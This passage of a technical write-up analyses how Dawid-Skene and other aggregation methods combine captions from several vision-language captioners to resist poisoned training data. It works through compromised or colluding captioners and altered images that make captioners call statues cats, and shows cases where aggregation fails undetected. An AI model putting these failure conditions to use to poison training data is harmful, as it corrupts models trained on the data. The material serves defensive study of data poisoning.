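The label drops the pigeons, the bench, the colour and the position of everything. "A black statue on top of a bench" would count as the same vote as A's caption. A manual breakdown of 160 prompts for image generators in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how much is lost. Entities (objects and their parts) made up 40.9% of the content, attributes such as colour and count 23.5%, relations 24.3%, and descriptions of the whole picture, such as its lighting, 11.3%. Even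 a complete list of objects would miss 59% of that content, and a single label keeps only one object.

### The cost of a long list

With 100 concepts, each captioner's confusion matrix has 9,900 free entries, and a fine-tuning set of 12,500 images, spread evenly across the concepts, has only 125 images for each row of 100 cells. *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm* (2024) rules out Dawid–Skene for a larger case, the plant-identification app Pl@ntNet, because its 11,425 species would require about 130 million entries for each user.

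Several simpler versions of the matrix need less data:

| Version | Free entries per captioner, 100 labels | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 9,900 | None |
| Six groups of similar labels | About 1,600 | Errors rarely cross groups |
| One accuracy per label | 100 | Errors fall evenly on all wrong labels |
| One accuracy overall | 1 | The same, and every label is equally hard |

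Pullin and colleagues describe the simpler version, which has one accuracy per label, and warn that it may give poor estimates for raters who are very inaccurate or antagonistic. For example, the captioner in the earlier matrix calls 60% of statues cats. With 100 labels, the simpler version spreads that 60% evenly over the 99 wrong labels, leaving about 0.6% for "cat". A "cat" vote from this captioner then adds log(0.95/0.00606) = 5.05 in favour of a cat over a statue. With the full matrix it would add only 0.46, so the simpler version gives the false vote eleven times the weight it should have.

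Grouping similar labels works well for honest mistakes. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, collected 40 labels from each of 67 crowd workers to simulate realistic annotators for 100 kinds of image. They split the 100 classes into six groups and found that workers confused classes from different groups only about 3% of the time. But an attacker can choose a confusion that people wouldn't make. The pairs in Wu and colleagues' experiments include cow and sunflower, and firework and drone. A grouped matrix has no separate cell for such a pair, so the attack falls under the small allowance for errors between groups.

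With a prior, the developer can keep the full confusion matrix. For 100 labels, the default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software adds 4.8 imaginary votes to the right label and 0.03 to each wrong one. If a captioner calls five out of five statues cats, it is estimated to label statues "statue" 37% of the time and "cat" 39% of the time. After 50 out of 50, the estimates are 8% and 86%. Both calculations assume that the developer knows which images show statues, but in practice EM has to infer this.

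The prior has to suit the number of labels in the list. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used 2 imaginary votes for the right label and 0.5 for each wrong one. With three labels, this assumes an accuracy of 67%. With 100 labels, the wrong ones would get 49.5 of the 51.5 votes, so the assumed accuracy would be below 4%.

Partial pooling estimates each annotator's matrix but pulls uncertain entries towards the average of all annotators. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, the most successful methods now use partial pooling, which copes well with sparse labels. It seems less suited to a panel of three captioners, because the average would come from so few. It would also pull a compromised captioner's entries towards those of the sound ones, so the fault would look smaller until enough images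 had accumulated.

### The same questions for every captioner

The developer can show each captioner the image and ask a set of yes/no questions instead of reducing a caption to one label. Each question has two possible labels, so it needs two free entries in a confusion matrix per captioner, or 200 for 100 questions.

*VGGSounder* (2025), which relabels a collection of videos, applies Dawid–Skene in this way. Each task is to decide whether a given class is present in the sound or the picture, and each annotator has one confusion matrix for all the tasks. Sharing a matrix across tasks reduces the data needed even further, but it would hide a captioner's failure on a single concept. If statues are one concept in 100, a captioner that misses every statue has an overall miss rate of only about 1%, while a separate matrix for statues would show a miss rate of 100%.

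Cho and colleagues set out rules for writing such questions. Each should ask about one fact, because a "no" to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that there is no motorcycle or that it is red. A question that depends on another should be skipped if the answer to the first is no, since models have denied that a motorcycle was present and then agreed that it was blue. Applied to the photograph of the statue, the answers might be:

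| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a statue? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a cat? | No | No | Yes |
| Is there a bench? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are there pigeons? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are there exactly two pigeons? | Yes | No | Skipped |
| Is the statue beside the bench? | Yes | Yes | Skipped |

The questions recover the count and the position, although the vote on the number of pigeons is a tie. Details that no question covers are still lost. Asking about 100 concepts takes 300 queries per image with three captioners. *ROVI* (2025), a recaptioned dataset for training image generators, limits the computation for a similar check by having a second VLM answer one yes/no question per object with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. Taking the questions from the captions requires even less computation, but no question about the bench will come up if all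 three captions leave it out.

A compromised captioner could also write "cat" in its captions but answer the questions correctly, so its answers wouldn't reveal the poisoning. Inferring the answers from the captions avoids this, but omissions are ambiguous. B's caption doesn't mention the bench, and that isn't evidence that B would answer "no" if asked whether there was one.

Captioners may also lean towards one answer. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2VL and Qwen2.5VL all favoured "yes", even when the right answer was "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some text-only models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". A two-by-two matrix can describe each captioner's bias, but it cannot correct for shared errors, where several captioners wrongly say "yes" to the same questions about the same images.

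The list should exclude questions that have no true answer for the Dawid–Skene model to estimate. For example, when Cho and colleagues asked people whether a picture was "highly detailed", the people disagreed with one another as well as with the models.

Multiple-choice questions are a compromise between a single label and many yes/no answers. *WISE* (2025), which applies Dawid–Skene to debates between multimodal models, has the models choose from *K* fixed answers. *SCoOP* (2026), which also pools several VLMs, asks each one the same multiple-choice question several times and treats the share of answers for each option as a probability. Neither method interprets free-text captions, so their results provide little evidence of how well label extraction works.

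### Grouping captions by meaning

Clustering needs no list of concepts. The usual test puts two texts in the same group if each follows from the other (bidirectional entailment). *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a program compares each new text with the existing groups and starts a new group if none match.

Applied strictly, this test would put A, B and C in three separate groups. A mentions a bench that B leaves out, B mentions a park, and they disagree about the pigeons. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) points out the same weakness with two correct answers about mammals, which fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs". Long captions nearly always differ in some detail, so a strict test would often put each captioner's answer in its own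 group, leaving no majority.

*VISTA* (2026), a method for measuring how much VLM answers diverge, uses a looser test. A language model compares the core claims of two answers and ignores differences in wording or level of detail. Under this test, A and B would probably form one group and C another. C's cat would be outvoted, but the test would miss B's third pigeon and might also miss a false colour. VISTA also merges groups that share a member. If a fourth captioner wrote "a white cat statue on a bench", the language model might match it with both A and C, which would put statues and cats in the same group.

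Comparing embeddings takes less computation than testing entailment. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their embeddings. Neither approach fully reproduces human judgement. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two entailment methods and an embedding method with groups made by people. Scores ran from 0.60 to 0.89 across several measures on which 1 is a perfect match, and no method was best on all of them.

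Grouping each image's captions separately leaves Dawid–Skene without common categories for a confusion matrix, because "group 1" may mean statues in one image and buses in the next. The developer can still take a majority vote or estimate one overall accuracy per captioner. To keep the full matrix, the developer has to group captions across the whole dataset or name every group from a fixed list, and a fixed list has all the drawbacks described above.

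### Measuring the distance between captions

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that need no categories, only distances between annotations. The developer chooses how to measure these distances. The simplest method, Smallest Average Distance, selects the annotation closest on average to the others.

One of the paper's examples compares three English translations of an Urdu sentence. The first two are 0.43 apart, and the garbled third is 0.86 from the first and 0.88 from the second. The first translation is chosen because it has the smallest average distance from the others, 0.646, compared with 0.655 for the second and 0.867 for the third.

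Captions are harder, because correct ones need not share many words. A simple distance is 1 minus the share of distinct words that two captions have in common:

| Pair | Words in common | Distinct words in both together | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 22 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 5 | 17 | 0.71 |
| B and C | 4 | 18 | 0.78 |

The average distances are 0.76 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.74 for C, so the method picks C, the caption with the cat. This is because C shares the white colour and the bench with A and the park with B, while "statue" and "sculpture" count as different words. A distance based on embeddings should treat the two words as close and might reverse the result. The choice of distance therefore determines which false captions survive. A false detail that it counts as a small difference, perhaps two pigeons instead of three, will have little effect on a caption's average.

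Braylan and colleagues' main model, Multidimensional Annotation Scaling, also uses each annotator's record. It represents the annotations of an item as points around the unknown truth, which sits at the origin, and selects the one nearest to it. If *x*ᵤ is the point for annotator *u* on item *i*, the model assumes

distance between *u* and *v* ~ Normal(‖*x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ‖, σ)

*x*ᵤ ~ Normal(0, γᵤδᵢ*I*),

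where γᵤ describes the annotator's typical error, δᵢ describes the item's difficulty and *I* is the identity matrix, which makes all directions alike. Points from annotators with a small γ therefore tend to lie closer to the truth. Basic Dawid–Skene has no such difficulty term.

But a single γ can't show that a captioner is bad at one concept. Suppose its captions are usually 0.5 away from the other captioners' captions, but 0.9 away for statues, which make up 1% of the images. Its overall average is 0.504, which looks ordinary. Distances also don't show whether a caption named the wrong object or used unusual wording.

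Methods for crowdsourced text have similar limits. *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations* (Li, 2024) describes RASA, which resembles EM. It estimates each true answer by averaging the embeddings of the workers' answers, gives more weight to workers whose answers lie close to these estimates, and repeats. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) notes that the average of several caption embeddings summarises what several people mentioned and isn't meant to represent every detail. *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY* (2021) tests ROVER, a method from speech recognition, on transcriptions. ROVER lines up the texts and takes a majority vote on each word. This suits transcriptions of the same speech, but A's and B's captions have no common word order to line up.

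### From the winning label back to a caption

An image generator can't learn much from the single word "statue", so the developer still needs a caption. The simplest choice is one of the captions that match the winning label, here A's or B's, perhaps from the captioner with the better record for statues. This keeps natural wording, but the vote checked only the word "statue". If the developer picks B's caption, the generator trains on a description of three pigeons when the image shows two. This method also can't produce a caption better than the best one available.

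In Li's experiments on crowdsourced text, people and language models read the workers' answers and wrote new ones that were better than the originals. For captions, the instructions matter a great deal. *IC3* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2023) has a language model combine several captions from one captioner into a single caption with details from all of them. People found the results more helpful than those of leading captioners more than two-thirds of the time. But such a method combines details without voting on them, so given A, B and C, it could produce a caption with a statue, some pigeons and a cat.

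A safer rewrite keeps only what the votes support:

- *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) removes sentences that mention objects with low confidence scores, then writes a new caption from the rest.
- *PDA* (2026), a defence against altered images, asks a language model to keep the original caption or correct it as little as possible, using answers to smaller questions about the image.
- *MHPR* (2026) comes closest to a full panel. Three VLMs write captions, and a language model sorts their content into fields, takes a vote on the fields that differ and writes the final caption. It can flag fields with too little agreement for a person to check.

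A cautious rewrite of the photograph's caption would be "a white marble statue beside a wooden bench, with pigeons on its shoulders", which leaves out the disputed number of pigeons. If the posterior for the main label is low, the developer can discard the image instead.

### One extractor for every caption

In MHPR, the same language model reads all the captions, takes the vote and writes the result. VISTA also relies on one judge. Using a single extractor is convenient, but any mistake it makes can affect every vote on an image.

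Suppose there are two equally common labels and three captioners that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. All three are wrong on 0.1% of images. If the extractor gives all three captions the same wrong label on 5% of images, the three votes are wrong together on about 5.1% of images. Each vote is then right 85.5% of the time. A model that used this accuracy but assumed independent errors would assign a unanimous vote a 99.5% probability of being right. Unanimous votes would actually be right 93% of the time, because the extractor's mistakes correlate the votes even though the captioners' own errors are still independent.

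An extractor that also uses the image is riskier, because an altered image can mislead it directly. Wu and colleagues used CLIP to choose an image's main concept from the candidates in its caption, a step that a defender might copy, but their prepared attack fooled CLIP as well as the captioners. Altered pixels can't directly mislead an extractor that uses only the text, although it can still misread "statue of a cat" in every caption.

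Using a different extractor for each captioner would help, because the model could then estimate an extractor's regular mistakes as part of that captioner's confusion matrix. The benefit shrinks if the extractors are closely related models that misread the same phrases. Developers can also test an extractor on its own with captions whose labels are known, which requires people to read text but not to check images.

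## Can the model find a captioner that is itself compromised?

A confusion matrix can exactly describe a compromised captioner whose errors are stable, such as one that writes "cat" for a fixed share of statue images. Calculations on small panels of captioners show when Dawid–Skene finds such a fault, and research on dishonest crowd workers provides some measurements.

### Four faults in a panel of three

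Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and statues. A sound captioner confuses the two on 1% of images of each kind, independently of the other captioners. In every case, captioner A is sound and C is compromised. B is compromised only in the last case, which has two rows in the table because the result depends on whether B and C miscaption the same statues.

| Fault | Fitted rate of "cat" on cats | Fitted rate of "cat" on statues | Statues labelled "cat" by majority vote | Statues labelled "cat" by Dawid–Skene |
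|---|---|---|---|---|
| C errs at random on 30% of images | C: 0.70 | C: 0.30 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| C writes "cat" for 30% of statues | C: 0.99 | C: 0.30 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| C swaps the two labels every time | C: 0.01 | C: 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| B and C each write "cat" for 30% of statues, independently | B, C: 0.99 | B, C: 0.30 | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| B and C write "cat" for the same 30% of statues | A: 0.76; B, C: 0.99 | A: 0.01; B, C: 0.006 | 30% | 30% |

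All the figures are calculated and assume a dataset large enough that chance has no effect. The fitted rates are those that best match the votes. Captioners not listed in a row have fitted rates of 0.99 and 0.01, the correct values for a sound captioner.

When errors are random, the model gives C's vote a weight of 0.85, compared with 4.60 for A and for B. If A and B agree, their label wins, and C breaks the tie on the roughly 2% of images where they disagree. A majority vote does the same, so estimating the weights has no benefit here.

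When captioner C labels 30% of statues "cat", Dawid–Skene again gives the same labels as the majority vote. If A and B vote "statue" and C votes "cat", the posterior for "cat" is only 0.03%. But the developer can see from the fitted confusion matrix which captioner is at fault and on which concept.

**Swapped labels.** The model clearly beats the majority vote here because it reverses C's votes, so the panel works as well as three sound captioners. This result depends on the rule for choosing between equivalent solutions. If the developer requires every captioner to do better than guessing, the model can't represent C's fault. Requiring this of only most captioners allows for one that swaps labels.

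If B and C have the same fault but choose their statues independently, both write "cat" for 9% of statues and outvote A on nearly all of these. The model still uses A's label. It has estimated that B and C often call statues cats, so their two "cat" votes add 2.39 in favour of a cat, while A's "statue" vote adds 4.60 against. Because the model depends heavily on A, it mislabels 1% of cats, compared with 0.03% for the majority vote.

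If B and C miscaption the same statues, the model attributes the errors to A. B and C are both wrong on 30% of statues, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent, and the model has no parameter for shared errors. The best fit therefore treats the disputed images as cats, which makes B and C appear almost perfect and A appear to miscaption 24% of cats as statues. The posterior probability of "cat" for a disputed statue is above 99.99%. The fit also reproduces the frequency of every pattern of votes exactly, so the developer would see no sign of a problem.

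The result is even worse if B and C both swap the labels on every image. The model then treats A as the captioner that swaps labels, and it reverses A's votes. Nearly every label comes out wrong, although A alone would have been right 99% of the time.

### How many images reveal a fault

Real datasets are finite, and even a sound captioner occasionally calls a statue a cat. In the easiest case, the developer knows which images show statues and wants to tell a faulty captioner from one with the normal error rate of 1%. If the faulty captioner calls 30% of statues cats, 14 statues are enough. The developer flags any captioner that calls at least two of them cats. This catches the faulty captioner 95% of the time and falsely flags a sound one 0.8% of the time.

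A developer who doesn't know which concept to suspect has to check every possible confusion, and with 100 labels and three captioners there are 29,700. A false-alarm rate of 0.8% would produce more than 200 false alarms, so the second column below uses a rate of one in 100,000 checks.

| Share of statues called "cat" | Statues needed to check one suspected confusion | Statues needed to check all 29,700 |
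|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 | 28 |
| 3% | about 730 | about 1,500 |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, with a 95% chance of catching the fault in each cell and a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in the first column.

A concept that appears in 0.04% of captions has about 40,000 images in a dataset of 100 million, which is plenty for detecting either fault. In a fine-tuning set of 12,500, it has only five, which is too few to detect even the cruder fault. A developer with a small set could instead estimate the captioners' confusion matrices on a large public collection, provided the captioners and prompts are the same.

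In practice the developer has to infer which images show statues from the votes. This makes little difference for the cruder fault, but it can matter for the subtler one if the other label is much more common. Suppose there are 100 cats for every statue. A and B will both label about one cat in 10,000 a statue, and those cats will make up about 1% of the images that A and B agree are statues. A sound C correctly labels them cats, but a simple count would treat those labels as errors and put C's error rate at 2% instead of 1%. The full model accounts for this, but it needs more images than the table gives to distinguish a 3% error rate from 1%.

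Failing to detect the subtler fault does little harm as long as the other two captioners are sound. With C at 3%, the model labels about 0.07% of statues "cat", whether or not anyone notices that C is compromised. Correcting the labels takes much less data than identifying the compromised captioner.

### Finding spammers

Most measurements of bad annotators come from crowdsourcing, where some workers click through tasks without looking at them. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answers don't depend on the true label, so that every row of the confusion matrix is the same. For two labels, their score is

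(α + β − 1)²,

where α is the annotator's accuracy on one label and β the accuracy on the other. A spammer scores 0 and a perfect annotator scores 1. Applied to the fitted matrices in the examples above, the formula gives these scores:

| Captioner | Score |
|---|---|
| Sound | 0.96 |
| Errs at random on 30% of images | 0.16 |
| Writes "cat" for 30% of statues | 0.48 |
| Swaps the two labels | 0.96 |
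| A, when B and C miscaption the same statues | 0.56 |
| B and C in that case | 0.97 |

A captioner that swaps the labels scores as well as a sound one. Raykar and Yu designed the score this way because EM can use reversed answers. In the last case, a developer who relied on the score would remove the only honest captioner.

The score also drops very little when an attack targets one concept among many. The version for more than two labels compares every pair of rows in the matrix. With 100 labels, a captioner that is otherwise perfect but writes "cat" for 30% of statues scores 0.996. If it does so for every statue, it scores 0.9998, because only one of the 4,950 pairs of rows is identical. To find a targeted fault, the developer has to look at the individual cells.

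Raykar and Yu remove spammers automatically by giving each annotator a prior that pulls the estimates towards guessing. Their program, SpEM, learns the strength of each prior from the data, removes annotators whose prior becomes very strong, and refits the model. They simulated five good annotators, with accuracies between 65% and 85%, and up to 100 spammers who all labelled the same 100 items. SpEM identified almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary EM with a fixed cut-off for classifying spammers identified about 40%.

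The labels themselves improved much less, since ordinary EM already gives spammers almost no weight. With more items, the two methods became equally accurate. SpEM also improved labels little on real annotations. On the bird species task that Zhang and colleagues also used, it removed 11 of the 39 annotators but was only slightly more accurate than EM, at 91% compared with 90%. On three other tasks, the two methods were equally accurate. In simulations where one of the two labels was rare, majority vote ranked the items better than either method, because there were too few examples to estimate accuracy on that label. The same problem could affect rare concepts in captions.

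Removing annotators works better with a large crowd than with a small panel. If a developer drops one of three captioners, the votes of the remaining two can't alone determine their error rates. A captioner that guesses at random causes the same problem even if it stays on the panel. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, note that even without adversaries, the simplest form of the Dawid–Skene model needs at least three annotators whose accuracy differs from that of a coin toss. The developer should therefore replace a faulty captioner or start with more than three.

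### Annotators who protect their reputation

Unlike a spammer, an attacker may try to look reliable, answering honestly on most items to keep a good reputation and then using it to mislead on the rest. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes an attack on crowdsourcing. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier work on categorical labels showed that methods which weight workers by reliability can perform rather poorly against malicious workers.

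Fang and colleagues extended this work to continuous labels, such as a score for the emotion in a text. They attacked truth discovery methods, which resemble EM and give more weight to workers whose scores are close to the average. In one of their datasets, 38 workers scored 700 texts from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69, which corresponds to a shift of about 9.7 points. At 20%, the malicious workers received higher weights than the honest ones, so the weights failed to expose the attackers and increased their influence.

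They also tested two defences. The first sorts the scores for each item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average in each group and uses the median of those averages. The operator can use it without knowing whether an attack is under way. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It reduced the error further, but the operator must know that there is an attack and how many workers are malicious. Both defences became less effective as the share of attackers grew.

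Neither defence works well on caption labels. Labels without an order can't be sorted, and with only two labels a median is a majority vote. The second defence could also backfire on a panel of three. If C alone writes "cat" for 30% of statues, removing C changes hardly any majority labels, because A and B already outvote it. Removing A or B leaves a tie on every one of those statues, so the rule would remove a sound captioner.

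In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) simulate small models scoring the answers of language models, with some of the scorers malicious. Combining the scores with a robust rule such as the median matched a reference measure of quality more closely than a plain average did. They also tested weights that change with each scorer's distance from the consensus. On a ten-point scale, a scorer's raw weight rises whenever its score is less than five points from the consensus, so a scorer that is always four points off still gains weight, though more slowly than an accurate one. Some honest scorers were so poorly suited to a task that their scores were negatively correlated with the reference, so a developer can't conclude from reversed labels alone that someone tampered with a captioner.

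### Guarantees against hostile annotators

Several methods provably work even if some annotators collude and answer however they like. All of them need something that distinguishes the honest group from the hostile one, usually size. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that if fewer than half of the raters are honest, an adversary can create a second group that behaves exactly like the honest one, but with the items shuffled. Each group agrees within itself equally well, so nobody can tell from the ratings which is honest.

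In their solution, the manager rates a few items personally. If a share α of the raters is reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, and the manager's ratings show which group to trust. This works even if the reliable raters are a minority, though their errors must still be independent. The number of items the manager must rate doesn't grow with the dataset.

The theorem itself is useless for a small panel. The number of ratings it requires from each rater is proportional to

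(1 / (βα³ε⁴)) × (items / raters),

where β is the share of items the manager wants to select and ε is the tolerated loss of quality. No rater can rate more items than there are, so the number of raters must be at least about 1/(βα³ε⁴). With two thirds of the raters reliable, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 67,500 raters, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. The idea of breaking the tie with a few labels checked by people doesn't depend on that number and works for three captioners too.

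Kleindessner and Awasthi avoid outside labels by assuming an honest majority with a small margin. They consider two labels and honest workers who each have a single error rate, the same for every item. If workers *j* and *k* have average error rates ε*ⱼ* and ε*ₖ*, the probability that they agree is

1 − ε*ⱼ* − ε*ₖ* + 2ε*ⱼ*ε*ₖ* + 2 Cov(*j*, *k*).

The last term is the covariance of the two workers' errors, which is positive if they tend to be wrong on the same items. Dawid–Skene assumes that it is zero for every pair once the true label is fixed. Here it is assumed to be zero only for pairs that include an honest worker, so the errors of two adversaries can have any covariance. The method looks for error rates and covariances that match the observed agreement and give a large enough group of workers zero covariance with every other worker. The honest group must contain about half of the workers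 plus two. If only half are honest, Kleindessner and Awasthi construct an example with two solutions in which the honest and hostile halves are swapped.

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) also assumes that each honest worker has a single accuracy, but it allows more than two labels and doesn't need every worker to label every item. As in the earlier calculation from agreement rates, the method uses each pair of workers to estimate one worker's skill from the other's. It then discards the few highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. In theory it tolerates about 16% adversaries in any realistic crowd. In tests on 17 real datasets with simulated adversaries, it was the most accurate method on 16, and on some large ones it withstood around half the workers being adversaries. Without adversaries, other methods sometimes did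 better.

With three captioners, the filter leaves nothing to average, because each captioner is compared with only two others and the filter discards the highest and lowest estimates. With five captioners, two estimates remain, but the condition under which Ma and Olshevsky prove exact recovery still isn't met. If every captioner labels every image, meeting that condition with one adversary takes at least seven captioners.

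*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) keeps the full confusion matrix, which would suit captioners better. Its method finds the annotators whose agreement rates have the structure that Dawid–Skene predicts and treats the others as adversaries. The method needs more than *K*² honest annotators, where *K* is the number of labels, which means at least five for a yes/no question and more than 10,000 for 100 labels. It also needs either one annotator known to be honest or an honest majority.

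*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) makes fewer assumptions about how honest workers err. When workers split between two labels for an item, one version of its method gives each side a penalty of 1, divided equally among the workers on that side. On a panel of three, the lone dissenter gets the full penalty and the other two get half each. Over many images this exposes a single compromised captioner, but when B and C miscaption the same statues, A gets the larger penalty. On five real datasets, removing up to ten of the worst-scoring workers improved the accuracy of six standard aggregation methods by 9.8% on average. The paper also proves that, against any such method, a group of sophisticated adversaries can make itself indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest workers.

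| Method | Main requirement | Hostile captioners covered on a panel of three to five |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Items rated by the manager, many raters | None |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | About half the panel plus two honest | None with three or four, at most one with five |
| Ma and Olshevsky | Enough overlapping pairs of honest workers | None |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | More than *K*² honest | None |
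| Jagabathula and colleagues | Honest majority, many workers for the error bounds | No useful bound |

The last column comes from applying each paper's conditions to a small panel. Adding a method from this literature to a panel of three wouldn't give the developer any proven protection, though the method might still work. Dawid–Skene has no guarantee against hostile annotators either, yet it handles one faulty captioner out of three.

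### Is an honest majority enough?

If three uncompromised captioners out of five label an image correctly, the majority vote is correct whatever the other two do. Dawid–Skene can still get the label wrong, because it can give the other two more weight. Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 annotators choosing among three labels. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and imitated honest annotators on the rest. Dawid–Skene performed well until about 20% of the annotators were adversaries. Beyond that it did worse than the majority vote, even though most annotators were still honest.

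The same thing can happen with five captioners, of which three are sound and two write "cat" for the same 30% of statues. If the dataset has equal numbers of cats and statues, EM reaches the correct labels. But if only 10% of the images show cats and 90% show statues, with the same 1% rate of ordinary errors, EM starting from the vote shares labels the disputed statues "cat". According to the fitted model, cats make up 37% of the images, and each sound captioner recognises only about 27% of them. This wrong solution has a higher likelihood than the correct one, so running EM from many starting points and keeping the best fit would not help.

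Two precautions help in this example. If EM starts from the majority label of each image instead of the vote shares, it stays with the correct labels. The developer can also reject any solution in which most captioners appear to give a wrong label more often than the right one, as the three sound captioners do here, where they appear to label 73% of the supposed cats as statues. Neither precaution would work on the panel of three, because B and C already determine the majority label and A still appears to label 76% of cats correctly.

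## What happens when the images are altered and the captioners are sound?

An altered image can make a good captioner fail on that image while leaving it just as accurate on all the others. The Dawid–Skene model can't represent this because, as Traganitis and Giannakis describe it, the model assumes that an annotator's answer depends on an item only through its true label. An altered photograph of a statue has the same true label as an unaltered one.

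Others have noticed the same limit in settings without an attacker. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) describes Dawid–Skene as a model for items of one type and as unsuitable for exams, where every question can be different. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that it ignores the difficulty of individual items. A sound captioner that captions a few altered images ends up with much the same record as the disguised crowd workers that Tahmasebian et al. describe in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, although nobody has tampered with the captioner.

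### A dataset with 125 altered statues

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cats and 10,000 of statues, and an attacker has altered 125 of the statue photographs so that captioners describe them as cats. Wu and colleagues also used 125 false captions per concept in their main fine-tuning experiment. On unaltered images, captioners A, B and C are each right 95% of the time, confuse cats and statues (in either direction) 1% of the time, and give some other label the other 4%. These errors are independent. Any captioner that the alterations don't fool labels all 125 altered images "statue". The results for this example are calculated from these assumptions.

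The model starts with the ordinary error rates, as if the developer had estimated them on clean images. A "cat" vote is then 95 times as likely for a cat as for a statue, and a "statue" vote is 95 times as likely for a statue as for a cat.

### If the alterations fool one captioner

When only C is wrong, the votes on each altered image are "statue", "statue" and "cat". Multiplying the number of images of each kind by the probability of these votes gives

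cat: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.095

statue: 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 90.25,

so the posterior for "cat" is 0.095/90.345, or about 0.1%. The panel restores the right label on all 125 images. If A and B also made their ordinary mistakes on the altered images, about three of the 125 would still end up as cats.

The M-step then updates the estimate of how often C labels a statue as a cat. C does this for about 99 of the 9,875 unaltered statues, and the altered ones bring the total to 224, so the estimated rate rises from 1% to 2.24%. The developer doesn't know that C's normal rate is 1%, so 2.24% suggests only a slightly inaccurate captioner, even though C was wrong on every altered image. The new rate lowers the posterior for "cat" a little further, to 0.05%, but the captions from A and B had already determined the labels, and a majority vote would have given the same ones.

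### If the alterations fool two captioners

Now B and C both report "cat", and only A reports "statue". The same calculation gives

cat: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.025

statue: 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.95,

and the posterior for "cat" is 9.025/9.975 = 0.90. For ordinary images this is correct, since about nine cats and one statue would receive these votes by chance. But the altered statues raise the number of images with these votes to about 135, and only nine of them, or 7%, show cats.

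In the M-step, each altered image counts as 0.905 of a cat and 0.095 of a statue. Together the 125 altered images add 113.1 cats, while the unaltered images still add about 1,000.

| Quantity | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cats | 1,000 | 1,000 + 113.1 | 1,113.1 |
| A calls a cat a statue | 1% | (10 + 113.1)/1,113.1 | 11.1% |
| B, or C, calls a cat a cat | 95% | (950 + 113.1)/1,113.1 | 95.5% |
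| B, or C, calls a statue a cat | 1% | (98.8 + 11.9)/9,886.9 | 1.12% |

A's accuracy on statues stays at 95%. With the new numbers, the E-step compares

cat: 1,113.1 × 0.1106 × 0.955 × 0.955 = 112.3

statue: 9,886.9 × 0.950 × 0.0112 × 0.0112 = 1.18,

which raises the posterior for "cat" to 0.99. A's vote was the only evidence for a statue, and the update has weakened it. At the start, a "statue" vote from A favoured a statue by 95 to 1, and now it does so by less than 9 to 1. Further rounds change little. The posterior settles at 0.993 and A's error rate on cats at about 12.5%.

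Starting EM with the correct label for every image would not prevent this. It would estimate that B and C each call 2.24% of statues cats. Multiplying the two rates as if the errors were independent would give an expected count of only about five statues with these votes, compared with nine cats. The posterior for "cat" on the altered images would be 0.65 after one round and 0.98 after two.

If the alterations fool all three captioners, they all agree on "cat", and its posterior is above 0.9999 from the beginning. All three also appear slightly more accurate on cats than they are.

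Medical researchers know this problem because they often use the same kind of model to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests may err together because they measure the same biomarker. Ignoring this can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the condition is. In the example, the model overestimates the number of cats by about 13%.

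According to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, the model overestimates accuracy when errors are positively correlated across the tests in general. Here only B and C err together, so the model overestimates their accuracy and underestimates A's. The p53 paper found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its laboratory data, and it cites work in which the independence assumption was reasonable. However, nobody had prepared its samples to fool the laboratories.

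### Rare concepts

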